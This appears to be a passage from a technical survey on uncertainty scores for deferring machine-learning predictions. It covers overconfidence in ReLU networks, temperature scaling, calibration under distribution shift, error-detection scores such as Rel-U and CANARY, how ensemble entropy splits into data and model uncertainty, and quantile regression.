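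The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides, and that within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A ray that leaves a convex region cannot enter it again, so beyond some distance the ray must stay in a single region. There, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows, so the gap between the logit with the highest rate and each of the others grows without limit.

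For example, suppose two logits grow by 0.3 and 0.1 per unit of α, ignoring the constants. The gap between them grows from 2 at α = 10 to 10 at α = 50, so the entropy falls from 0.53 to 0.0007 bits, although the input has only moved further from the training data. The theorem requires that no two logits have the same linear part within a region, a condition that Hein and colleagues expect practically any normally trained network to meet. Even then, two logits can tie for the highest growth rate in exceptional directions, but these make up a negligible share of all directions.

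A classifier's entropy far from its training data depends on its architecture. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms that shrink to zero as the input moves away from the training points. Far from all the training points, the logits are therefore nearly equal and the entropy is close to its maximum.

Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues tested how much of the effect remains by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images until a network classified them with 99.9% confidence. The median factor needed ranged from 1.5 to 28 across four data sets. After they brought the pixels back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still received more than 95% confidence.

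As a remedy, they also trained networks to give every class equal probability on noise images, including ones altered to maximize the network's confidence. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, average confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.11 on the altered noise and from 0.80 to 0.26 on photographs of house numbers. It stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training images.

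*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class to the architecture and proves that confidence in the original classes cannot become arbitrarily high far from the data. In ReLU networks, the extra class dominates the others far enough from the data. A system with this design should defer when the extra class has a high probability. Entropy over all the classes would be a poor guide because it is low when the extra class takes nearly all the probability.

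### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues describe temperature scaling, the usual correction for overconfidence, in four steps:

1. Train the network as usual and then fix its weights.
2. Compute its logits on labelled examples that were not used for training.
3. Find the single number T, the temperature, that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on those examples when every logit is divided by T before the softmax.
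4. Divide all logits by the same T when the network is in use.

Suppose a two-class network always has a gap of 10 between its logits but is right on only 88% of held-out examples. Dividing the logits by the best temperature, about 5, reduces the gap to 2 and the confidence to 0.88. The entropy rises from 0.0007 to 0.53 bits. The largest logit is still the largest after division, so the predicted class and the accuracy do not change.

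On CIFAR-100, this reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction, which fitted a whole matrix, raised the ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the held-out examples.

With two classes, temperature scaling cannot improve the choice of which inputs to defer. Entropy then depends only on the size of the gap between the two logits and falls as the gap grows. Temperature scaling divides every gap by the same T, so the inputs keep the same ranking by entropy.

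With three or more classes, the ranking by entropy can change, just as the ranking by maximum probability can:

| Logits | Entropy at T = 1 | Entropy at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, −10 | 0.53 bits | 1.12 bits |
| 4, 0, 0 | 0.26 bits | 1.41 bits |

At T = 1, the first prediction is more uncertain because its two leading classes are closer in probability. At T = 4, the second is more uncertain because both of its lower-ranked classes have substantial probabilities, while the first prediction's third class still has only 3%.

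The effect on real errors was small in Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, but Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, found a large change for one very poorly calibrated ImageNet network. They used a score called Doctor, which is the Brier measure, and set the threshold so that the system accepted 95% of the correct predictions. Temperature scaling reduced the share of errors accepted from 76.0% to 55.4%, and the ECE from 0.41 to 0.03. On the smaller CIFAR data sets, where the ECE was at most 0.06 before scaling, the share of errors accepted changed by at most three percentage points.

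### Classifiers under distribution shift

A temperature fitted on familiar data may be wrong for new conditions. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested this with 16 kinds of image distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration worsened as the distortions grew stronger. With temperature scaling, ECE was low on mildly distorted images but rose sharply on heavily distorted ones. Ensembles of ten networks were better calibrated under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the improvement. Single networks with twice as many filters showed no such improvement.

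Ovadia and colleagues also tested classifiers trained on handwritten digits on images of letters. With most methods, the predictions had very low entropy, although none of the digit labels could be right. When classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on images of house numbers, temperature scaling gave the highest entropy of the methods tested. But a temperature above 1 also raises the entropy of predictions on familiar images, which makes high entropy less useful as a sign that an image is unfamiliar.

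Some networks seem to become better calibrated under shift. According to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, this can happen when a network is underconfident on familiar data, because the overconfidence caused by the shift cancels some of that underconfidence. After temperature scaling removed the initial underconfidence, calibration error rose under shift for every model tested, including the newer ones.

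Poor calibration need not harm deferral if errors still have higher uncertainty scores than correct answers. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, measured this ranking for five ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct predictions from errors by maximum probability. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of familiar objects, ObjectNet is an independently collected set of photographs, and ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them.

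| Network | Standard test images | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.827 | 0.822 | 0.684 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.824 | 0.810 | 0.554 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.837 | 0.818 | 0.698 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.820 | 0.794 | 0.669 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.813 | 0.802 | 0.624 |

The ranking remains fairly reliable under moderate shifts. For ViT-B/16 it was also reliable under artificial noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions, with average AUROCs between 0.853 and 0.860. It is much worse on ImageNet-A, and for ResNet-50 it is barely better than chance there. ImageNet-A exaggerates the effect of a typical change of conditions, but it shows how poorly a classifier's confidence can indicate whether its answer is right when the images are misleading.

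Shin and Kim did not report Shannon entropy. Doctor, one of the closest scores they tested, had an AUROC on ImageNet-A within 0.005 of maximum probability's for all five networks. GEN, a generalised entropy that gives extra weight to small probabilities, was usually worse. For ViT-B/16, its average over 77 shifted test sets was 0.799, against 0.854 for maximum probability. Using more of the softmax output therefore does not by itself protect against confident errors.

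### Learning which confusions signal an error

Entropy treats all classes alike. A prediction of 90% cat and 10% dog has the same entropy as one of 90% cat and 10% ship, even if a classifier often confuses cats with dogs and never with ships. The relative uncertainty measure of Dadalto and colleagues, Rel-U, learns such differences from the classifier's past errors. Its score for an input is

s(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

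where pᵢ and pⱼ are softmax probabilities and dᵢⱼ is a learned weight for each pair of classes. If every pair of different classes has a weight of 1, the score is the Brier measure.

To learn the weights, Dadalto and colleagues run the classifier on labelled held-out examples and separate its correct predictions from its errors. For each pair of different classes, they compute the average of pᵢpⱼ in both groups. The weight is

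dᵢⱼ = max(0, λ × average over errors − (1 − λ) × average over correct predictions)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the groups. The weight of a class with itself is zero. A final rescaling of all the weights does not affect the ranking.

Suppose the average product for cat and dog is 0.20 among errors and 0.02 among correct predictions. With λ = 0.5, the weight is 0.09. If the average product for cat and ship is 0.01 among errors and 0.02 among correct predictions, the difference is negative and the weight is zero. The prediction of 90% cat and 10% dog has a score of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.016, while the one with 10% ship has a score of 0.

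Dadalto and colleagues compared scores by the percentage of errors accepted when 95% of correct predictions are accepted. A lower percentage is better.

| Network and data | Maximum probability | Doctor | Rel-U |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 32.7 | 21.5 | 18.3 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 45.1 | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 25.8 | 14.3 | 14.1 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 42.9 | 34.9 | 32.7 |

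Doctor, which has no learned weights, achieves most of Rel-U's gain over maximum probability. Rel-U and Doctor both used a tuned temperature and a small, tuned change to each image, while maximum probability used neither. In a separate test of DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 without this tuning, Rel-U accepted 32.7% of the errors and Doctor 31.1%, so the tuning probably accounts for much of the improvement. The methods had similar AUROCs, so the benefit is mainly at thresholds that accept nearly all correct predictions.

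Rel-U needs no access to the model beyond its softmax output, but it does need hundreds or a few thousand labelled held-out examples, with enough errors among them. A classifier with 94% accuracy makes about 60 errors on 1,000 examples, which is few for estimating a value for each of CIFAR-10's 45 pairs of classes. ImageNet's thousand classes form almost 500,000 pairs.

The measure also has limited ability to detect the most confident errors. If one class has a probability of 0.9999, the product of any two different classes' probabilities is at most 0.0001, so the score is tiny whatever the weights. Such an error can score higher than correct predictions only if those predictions are similarly confident or involve pairs of classes with much lower weights.

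### Looking behind the softmax

Shin and Kim's method, CANARY, adds information from inside the network. An image classifier computes its logits from a list of numbers called features, 768 of them in ViT-B/16. Maximum probability is a single number, so for any given image, a small change in the features affects it to first order along only one direction in this 768-dimensional space. Small changes in the other 767 directions leave it almost unchanged. An image can therefore have unusual features for its predicted class and still get a confident prediction.

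CANARY measures how unusual an image's features are for the predicted class. It first removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, because these mostly carry class information that is already in the softmax output. It then measures the distance, in the remaining features, from the new image to the 100th-nearest training image of the predicted class.

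The method then converts this distance and the maximum probability into two values between 0 and 1, by comparing each with its values for correctly classified validation images. Higher values mean a more typical or more confident prediction. The final score is

S = w ln(confidence value) + (1 − w) ln(typicality value)

where the weight w comes from ordinary validation images and a higher S means a more trustworthy prediction. Take w = 0.8. An image with a confidence value of 0.9 and a typicality value of 0.01 has a score of −1.01, and one with 0.5 for both has −0.69. The first image is more confidently classified, but CANARY would defer it first.

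CANARY's average gains are small. Over 77 shifted test sets for each network, it raised the mean AUROC from 0.854 to 0.855 for ViT-B/16 and from 0.832 to 0.841 for EfficientNet-B4. The largest gain for a whole natural data set was on ImageNet-R with EfficientNet-B4, from 0.813 to 0.841. Networks whose maximum probability ranked errors poorly on ordinary images tended to gain more. CANARY is also unlikely to lower the AUROC, which was at least as high as that of maximum probability in 379 of 385 comparisons and never dropped by more than 0.0002.

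CANARY needs no retraining and no examples of shifted images, but it needs labelled validation images and access to the network's features. A hospital that buys a classifier and receives only its probabilities could not use CANARY. The method also stores features from the training images, which take about 0.6 GB for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, and adds roughly 50 microseconds to each prediction on a desktop graphics card.

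Even with CANARY, AUROCs on ImageNet-A were only 0.56 to 0.71 across the five networks. Shin and Kim acknowledge that the method cannot detect an error when an image has features typical of the wrong class. They did not test medical images, but a malignant lesion with features typical of benign ones would score high on both confidence and typicality, so CANARY would not flag the error.

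## Splitting an ensemble's entropy into data and model uncertainty

A single entropy value does not show why a prediction is uncertain. A classifier may give a skin lesion equal chances of being benign or malignant because the lesion is borderline, or because the training data contained nothing like it. The entropy is 1 bit either way, but comparing several models' predictions can help distinguish the two causes.

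### Agreement and disagreement between models

If two models both give probabilities of (0.5, 0.5), their average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit. If one model gives (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the average and its entropy are the same, but each model's own prediction has zero entropy and the two predictions contradict each other.

The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction, its total entropy, splits into two parts that distinguish these cases. Let pₘ be the prediction of model m and p̄ the average over all the models. The cross-entropy identity from the section on Shannon entropy, with pₘ as the true probabilities and p̄ as the prediction, gives

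−Σₖ pₘₖ log p̄ₖ = H(pₘ) + KL(pₘ, p̄)

where pₘₖ is model m's probability for class k and KL is the relative entropy. Averaging over the models turns the left side into H(p̄), because the average of pₘₖ is p̄ₖ. Therefore

H(p̄) = mean of H(pₘ) + mean of KL(pₘ, p̄)

The mean entropy of the members is the usual estimate of data uncertainty. The mean relative entropy, which is the mutual information between the class and the choice of model, is the usual estimate of model uncertainty. If someone picks a model at random and draws a class from its prediction, the mutual information is the average number of bits that knowing the model provides about the class.

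| Model 1 | Model 2 | Total entropy | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

Mutual information is zero whenever the models agree, even if they agree on a wrong answer.

Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout are two common ways to get several predictions. A deep ensemble consists of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights, usually five to ten because training takes a lot of computation. Monte Carlo dropout uses only one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and leaving it on afterwards gives a slightly different prediction each time the network processes the same input.

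### The argument for mutual information

The argument starts from a probability distribution over the models that might be right. If we knew the right model, the only uncertainty left would be data uncertainty, which is the entropy of that model's prediction. Since we don't, we estimate data uncertainty by averaging the entropy over the plausible models. Any total entropy above that average must come from not knowing which model is right.

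This reasoning assumes that the difference between the two entropies matches what people mean by model uncertainty. It also assumes that the plausible models' own entropies are a fair estimate of the data uncertainty, and that an ensemble's members represent the plausible models.

### Ignorance and conflict

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that mutual information does not measure ignorance. Let θ be the probability that a lesion is malignant. A learner with no information might consider every θ between 0 and 1 equally plausible. The average prediction is then 0.5, and the total entropy is 1 bit. The average entropy over all values of θ is 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is only 0.28 bits.

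Another learner knows that lesions of this kind are either all malignant or all benign, and considers both equally likely. The total entropy is again 1 bit, but each possibility has zero entropy, so the mutual information is 1 bit, the highest possible value. This learner knows more than the first but has a higher score for model uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses.

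They also object that mutual information depends on where the predictions lie as well as how far apart they are. For example, two models that predict probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 have a mutual information of 0.007 bits. Two that predict 0.90 and 1.00 are just as far apart but have 0.052 bits, about seven times as much.

Spreading belief out around the same average raises the mutual information, because entropy is concave and the spread lowers the mean member entropy while leaving the total entropy unchanged. The further claim that mutual information can fail to rise in this case therefore appears to be mistaken. The example Wimmer and colleagues give also moves the average, from 0.70 to 0.50.

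The objection about ignorance is weaker because two of Wimmer and colleagues' requirements conflict. They want model uncertainty to be highest when the belief is uniform over θ, and to rise when a belief is spread out without changing its mean. If the second requirement is strict, no measure can meet both. Moving each θ in the uniform belief to 1 with probability θ, and to 0 otherwise, spreads the belief out but keeps its mean. The result puts half the probability on θ = 0 and half on θ = 1, so a measure that always rises with spread must give it a higher value than the uniform belief.

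### The reply from log loss

Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), four of whom also wrote the critique, give the best defence of the split in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*. They define each part by the loss a predictor cannot avoid. With log loss, total entropy is the lowest expected loss given the current belief. The mean member entropy is the expected loss after learning the true θ, and mutual information is the reduction in expected loss from learning it.

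This reading explains the two values in the lesion example. For the learner with no information, learning θ saves only 0.28 bits on average, because most values of θ leave the diagnosis uncertain. For the learner with the even bet, learning θ settles the diagnosis. Mutual information measures how much knowing the right model would improve this prediction, not how little the learner knows about the model. Sale and colleagues add that statisticians and decision theorists dispute whether uncertainty should be highest for a uniform belief.

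A similar defence applies to the dependence on location. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) show that with two classes and plenty of training data, mutual information in nats is approximately

variance of the predicted probability / [2p(1 − p)]

where p is the true probability. The denominator is smallest when p is near 0 or 1. Jain and Bates consider this reasonable, because when the outcome is nearly certain but the prediction is not, there is more to gain from learning.

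Variance can serve as a measure that ignores location. Sale and colleagues treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question and split its variance into the mean of θ(1 − θ), for data uncertainty, and the variance of θ, for model uncertainty. This removes the objection about location but not the one about ignorance, because the variance of θ is lower for the uniform belief (0.083) than for the even bet (0.25).

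Computing the split for each class can also show which diagnosis is in doubt, which a single total would not. For one cancer patient's PET/CT image, an ensemble had little data or model uncertainty about melanoma but a lot of both about lung cancer and lymphoma.

### When the members have learned too little

The log-loss defence depends on sound beliefs about the models. Without them, the mean member entropy can be a poor estimate of data uncertainty. For example, a network that has learned little may give all classes similar probabilities, and the formula counts the resulting high entropy as data uncertainty even though more training data would remove it.

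Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available data, using deep ensembles and a Laplace approximation, which draws models from around a single trained network. In three of four experiments, the estimate of data uncertainty started high and fell as the training set grew, even though the images were no more ambiguous when the training set was small.

The two methods also divided uncertainty differently. After training on tall and wide rectangles, both had higher total entropy on irregular polygons, which belong to neither class. The Laplace approximation assigned almost all of the increase to model uncertainty, as it should for unfamiliar inputs. The deep ensemble assigned some to model uncertainty and some to data uncertainty, so a high estimate of data uncertainty is not good evidence that an input is ambiguous.

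### Small ensembles and large networks

Mutual information from a small ensemble is too low on average. If each member is equally likely to predict (1, 0) or (0, 1), the correct value is 1 bit. Two members agree half the time, which gives an average estimate of 0.5 bits. With five members, the average is 0.83 bits.

Ensemble size also limits which combinations of data and model uncertainty are possible, as Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) found in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. If each of five members assigns probability 1 to one of two classes, the votes can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the mutual information is 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits. Any value in between requires at least one member to give both classes some probability, and that member's entropy counts as data uncertainty.

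The restriction matters most for confident predictions. Suppose four members give class A a probability of 1 and the fifth gives it 0.98. The total entropy is 0.038 bits, of which mutual information makes up 0.009 bits, or 25%. This is the largest share possible for five members with two classes and the same total entropy. With 50 members, the largest share is 62%. The impossible combinations all have a mean member entropy of at most 1/N bits for N members, so larger ensembles have fewer of them. Christensen and colleagues proved the exact boundary for two classes and conjecture that it has the same form for more classes.

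This helps explain why estimated model uncertainty shrinks as networks grow. Christensen and colleagues trained ensembles and dropout networks with 4 million to 41 million parameters on photographs and handwritten digits. Both parts of the entropy fell as the networks grew, and the share due to mutual information dropped to about 20% in the largest. Larger networks are more confident, so more of their predictions fall in the range where mutual information cannot make up a large share of a small ensemble's entropy.

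There are other causes besides the limit. Christensen and colleagues cite a proposal by Andreas Kirsch that a large network acts internally as an ensemble, which averages out much of the disagreement between several such networks. They also cite Fellaji and Pennerath's earlier finding that model uncertainty shrank with network size even when training data were scarce. A drop in mutual information after switching to a larger network is therefore weak evidence that the network has fewer gaps in what it has learned.

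### Whether the members represent the plausible models

The members of a deep ensemble differ only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training examples. A different sample of training data would also produce different models. Jain and Bates compared these two sources of variation by training ensembles on randomly reweighted versions of the training data. They split the resulting mutual information into a part due to seeds and a part due to the data.

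| Data set | Data part ÷ seed part | Deep ensemble ÷ seed part | Rank correlation of ensemble and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News articles | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The seed part was larger on all four data sets, and an ordinary deep ensemble captured most of it. Jain and Bates see this as the reason deep ensembles work well. The evidence for this is weakest on the skin lesion data set, which had only 900 training images. The ensemble captured roughly half of the two parts combined on that data set, compared with more than three quarters on CIFAR-10.

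Jain and Bates also proved that their combined estimate approaches the correct mutual information as the training data grow. But the proof assumes that training finds a single best model, in which case the seed would make no difference. The large contribution from the seed therefore suggests that real networks do not meet this assumption.

Young reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from the hidden-bit example, in which all the training data come from one region and the bit determines the labels in another. In a noisy version, the labels in the second region match the bit 90% of the time, and the correct mutual information there is 0.53 bits. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks with log loss. The ensembles' estimate of the mutual information fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, although the correct value had not changed.

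The estimate collapsed because a network trained with log loss on many versions of this problem, each with its own hidden bit, minimizes its average loss by predicting 0.5 in the second region. All eight networks learned to do this, so their predictions matched. In an ensemble that correctly represented uncertainty about the hidden bit, some members would have predicted 0.1 and others 0.9.

Deep ensembles trained on a single data set can have a different problem, which is that their disagreement depends on how the weights were initialised. Young analysed linear models with more parameters than training examples, which can fit the data perfectly in many ways. Doubling the scale of the random starting weights quadrupled the variance of the ensemble's predictions, even though the training data were the same. Real ensembles lie somewhere between these two cases, so their disagreement may partly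 reflect training settings.

The version without noise also shows that mutual information cannot be defined as the part of uncertainty that more training data removes, because it stays at 1 bit however much data comes from the first region. One could reply that the uncertainty is still reducible in principle. Young accepts this but points out that reducibility then depends on what data someone can collect. In practice, many systems respond to high model uncertainty by collecting more data from the usual source.

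Uncertainty falls slowly when the usual data source contains few relevant examples. If one example in 1,000 comes from the second region of the noisy problem, at least a quarter of the uncertainty remains after 780 examples, and after 10,000 it is below 0.03 bits. A hospital that rarely sees a condition might therefore do better to obtain cases from a specialist clinic than to wait for its own.

### Language models and ambiguous questions

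Ambiguity can make uncertainty scores fail in language models too. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The illusion of certainty*. According to Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, the study found that existing estimators fell to near-random performance when data uncertainty was more than trivial.

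*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) suggests a reason. Given an ambiguous question, language models tended to choose one interpretation and answer it confidently, and almost never asked for clarification. Their repeated answers agreed, so scores based on disagreement were low, even lower than for questions the models answered wrongly. When a question had several correct answers, the variety of correct answers raised the scores, which made them harder to distinguish from those of wrong answers.

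Training several large language models to compare them is usually too expensive, so Grünefeld and colleagues estimate both kinds of uncertainty from one model. They use the variance split instead of entropy. For model uncertainty, they measure how much small changes in the model's parameters change the predicted probability. Adding the two parts gave an average AUROC of 0.63 for detecting wrong answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the result was close to chance.

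### Catching errors and unfamiliar inputs

Total entropy should be the better score for catching errors, since either kind of uncertainty can make a prediction wrong. Inoshita and Ueno (2026) tested this in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*. Their classifiers assigned one of 28 emotions to each Reddit comment. Three to five people had labelled each comment, and they often disagreed. The classifiers learned from the share of people who chose each emotion, and a prediction counted as correct if it matched the majority label. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors.

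| Method | Total entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 30 output layers sampled during training | 0.698 | 0.639 |
| Dropout, 20 passes | 0.679 | 0.537 |
| Deep ensemble, 5 output layers | 0.679 | 0.526 |

Mutual information was worse with all three methods and barely better than chance with two of them. A single classifier's entropy had an AUROC of 0.683, so the dropout and ensemble versions did not improve on it. When people disagree about a comment, even a good classifier will often miss the majority label, and mutual information leaves out this source of error. The test was also hard for mutual information because the members shared a fixed language model and differed only in a small output layer.

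The mean member entropy reflected some of the human disagreement. With the sampled output layers, its rank correlation with disagreement across emotions was 0.49 on validation data and 0.34 on test data. These figures are imprecise because the comparison covered only about 23 emotions.

Mutual information should be better than total entropy at detecting unfamiliar inputs, because ambiguous but familiar inputs would not cause false alarms. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that total entropy can be misleading for this purpose. Sale and colleagues report that, using mutual information, a five-network ensemble trained on pictures of clothing detected handwritten digits with an AUROC of 0.895, and an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.760. The variance measure gave similar results, 0.882 and 0.761.

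These figures show that mutual information can detect unfamiliar images, but not that it does so better than total entropy. Christensen and colleagues left three classes out of training and treated them as unfamiliar. Mean member entropy, which is supposed to measure data uncertainty, often detected these classes better than mutual information did. A system that defers cases based on one score should therefore start with total entropy and add mutual information only if it improves results on realistic unfamiliar inputs.

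The split can also be used to choose which new examples people should label. Labelling the inputs with the highest mutual information is meant to avoid wasting effort on ambiguous ones. Inoshita and Ueno tried this three times, with 20 rounds of 500 comments each time. The final accuracy was 30%, 8% and 20%, compared with about 46% when they chose comments by total entropy and 45% when they chose at random. They attribute the failure to the method choosing too many comments from rare emotion classes, and suggest that selecting more varied batches might help.

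## Quantile regression and interval width

For a regressor, the width of the prediction interval replaces entropy as the measure of uncertainty. Quantile regression estimates the two ends of the interval directly, without assuming a particular distribution for the outcomes.

### Conditional quantiles and the pinball loss

Consider all patients whose scans have the same features x, and let F(y | x) be the share of them whose tumour measures at most y mm. The conditional quantile at level τ, a number between 0 and 1, is the smallest y at which this share reaches τ:

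Q_τ(x) = min{y : F(y | x) ≥ τ}

(From here on, τ stands for a quantile level and not for a deferral threshold.)

In practice hardly any two patients have exactly the same features, so nobody can sort the outcomes at x and read off the quantile. The model has to learn it from a loss function that is lowest at the quantile. Squared error is unsuitable because it is lowest at the mean. The pinball loss for a prediction q and an outcome y is

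ℓ_τ(y, q) = τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q

With τ = 0.95, the loss is 0.95 for a prediction that is 1 mm too low and 0.05 for one that is 1 mm too high. The loss for an underestimate is 19 times the loss for an overestimate of the same size, so the best prediction is one that few outcomes exceed. With τ = 0.5, the two losses are equal, and the best prediction is the median.

To find where the expected loss is lowest, suppose that q rises by a tiny amount. The outcome is above q with probability 1 − F(q), and the loss then falls at a rate of τ. Otherwise, with probability F(q), the loss rises at a rate of 1 − τ. The expected loss therefore changes at the rate

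(1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to q is negative while F(q) is below τ, so raising q lowers the loss, and positive once F(q) is above τ. The expected loss is lowest when q is the τ-quantile, where F(q) = τ. If F jumps from below τ to above it, the minimum is at the jump.

For example, let τ = 0.7 and let the outcomes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 be equally likely. Then 60% of the outcomes are at most 3 and 80% are at most 4, so F first exceeds 0.7 at 4.

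| Prediction q | Average loss | Average loss if the 10 were 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.60 | 14.20 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 13.90 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 13.80 |
| 5 | 1.30 | 13.90 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 14.40 |

### Outcomes beyond the quantile

Replacing the 10 with 100 adds 12.6 to every loss in the table, so the best prediction is still 4, while the mean rises from 4 to 22. A quantile depends on how many outcomes lie above it, not how far above it they are. Koenker (2016), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, describes quantiles as local because probability can move around on either side of the median without changing it.

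This makes quantile regression robust to outliers, which is useful if the 100 is a typing error but a drawback if it is real. For example, if the outcomes are days in intensive care, a hospital that sees only the 70% quantile cannot tell whether one patient in five will stay for 10 days or 100.

The expected shortfall measures what the quantile leaves out. It is the average outcome in the tail beyond the quantile, and for high outcomes it equals

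q + E[max(Y − q, 0)] / (1 − τ)

where Y is the outcome and q its τ quantile. In the example this is 8 days with the original outcomes and 68 days with the altered ones. *Deep neural expected shortfall regression with tail-robustness* (2025) estimates the equivalent for low outcomes in two steps, with one network for the quantile and a second for the expected shortfall. The estimate is harder to make than a quantile because it depends on the sizes of rare outcomes, and a few wrong records can distort it.

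### From straight lines to forests and neural networks

Median regression is much older than quantile regression. Koenker traces it to Boscovich, who fitted lines in the eighteenth century by minimising the sum of absolute errors, and to an algorithm that Edgeworth published in 1888. *Regression Quantiles* (Koenker and Bassett, 1978) extended the idea to other quantiles. Its model predicts each quantile as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, with weights chosen to minimise the total pinball loss.

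Almost exactly a fraction τ of the training data falls below the fitted τ quantile. With n cases and p coefficients, the number of cases strictly below it is normally between τn − p and τn. For a 90% quantile with 1,000 patients and five coefficients, that is between 895 and 900 patients. This holds even when a straight line is the wrong shape, because predictions that are too low for some patients balance predictions that are too high for others. A correct overall proportion is therefore weak evidence that the quantile is accurate for any one patient.

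Quantile forests can follow more complicated patterns. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which sorts the training cases into small groups called leaves. An ordinary forest keeps only the average outcome in each leaf. Meinshausen (2006), in *Quantile Regression Forests*, keeps all the outcomes and estimates quantiles as follows:

1. Find the leaf that the new input falls into in each tree.
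2. Within each tree, divide a total weight of 1 equally among the training cases in that leaf.
3. Average each training case's weight over all the trees.
4. Sort the cases by outcome and add up the weights until they reach τ.

Suppose there are two trees. A new tumour shares a leaf with cases of 12, 14, 15 and 20 mm in the first tree, and with only the 14 and 15 mm cases in the second. The four cases have average weights of 0.125, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.125, so the 10% quantile is 12 mm and the 90% quantile is 20 mm.

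Meinshausen compared forests with linear models and single quantile trees on five data sets of 51 to 506 cases. No other method had a significantly lower pinball loss than the forest on any data set. Interval widths varied a lot between inputs, and on some days the forest could predict the next day's ozone level five times more accurately than on others.

A neural network can perform quantile regression with only a change of loss function. The slope of the pinball loss is −τ when the outcome is above the prediction and 1 − τ when it is below, so ordinary gradient descent can minimise it. A single network can have one output for the 5% quantile and another for the 95% quantile, and train on the sum of their losses.

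### One network for all quantiles

A network with fixed outputs predicts only the quantiles chosen before training. *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning* (Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz, 2018) removes this restriction with simultaneous quantile regression, which makes the quantile level τ an extra input to the network. Each time the method uses a training example, it draws a new random τ between 0 and 1 and calculates the pinball loss at that level. After training, running the network on the same scan with τ = 0.05 and τ = 0.95 gives the ends of a 90% interval, and other values of τ give other intervals.

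*Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) applies the method to forecasting and points out that a fixed list of quantiles describes only part of the distribution. However, when τ is drawn at random, only one draw in 50 is below 0.01 or above 0.99, so the network is rarely trained at the levels that matter most for rare, severe outcomes.

### Why interval width serves as a score

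If the 5% and 95% quantiles are correct, an outcome has a 90% chance of falling between them, but estimated intervals often contain fewer than 90% of outcomes. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) uses the length of the interval as the uncertainty and its centre as the prediction.

The argument for using interval width as an uncertainty score is that predictions are likely to be further off where outcomes are more spread out. If the outcome distribution has the same shape at every input and differs only in location and scale, the expected error of the median is a fixed fraction of the width (0.24 for a normal distribution), so width ranks inputs perfectly by expected error.

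When the shape of the predicted distribution varies between cases, interval width can rank their uncertainty wrongly. Suppose the right dose of a drug for patient A is 10 mg with probability 92%, 0 mg with probability 4% and 20 mg with probability 4%. For patient B, the right dose is equally likely to be anywhere between 9 and 11 mg. A's 5% and 95% quantiles are both 10 mg, so the 90% interval has zero width, while B's is 1.8 mg wide. Yet a prediction of 10 mg has an average absolute error of 0.8 mg for A and 0.5 mg for B, and only A is at risk of an error of 10 mg.

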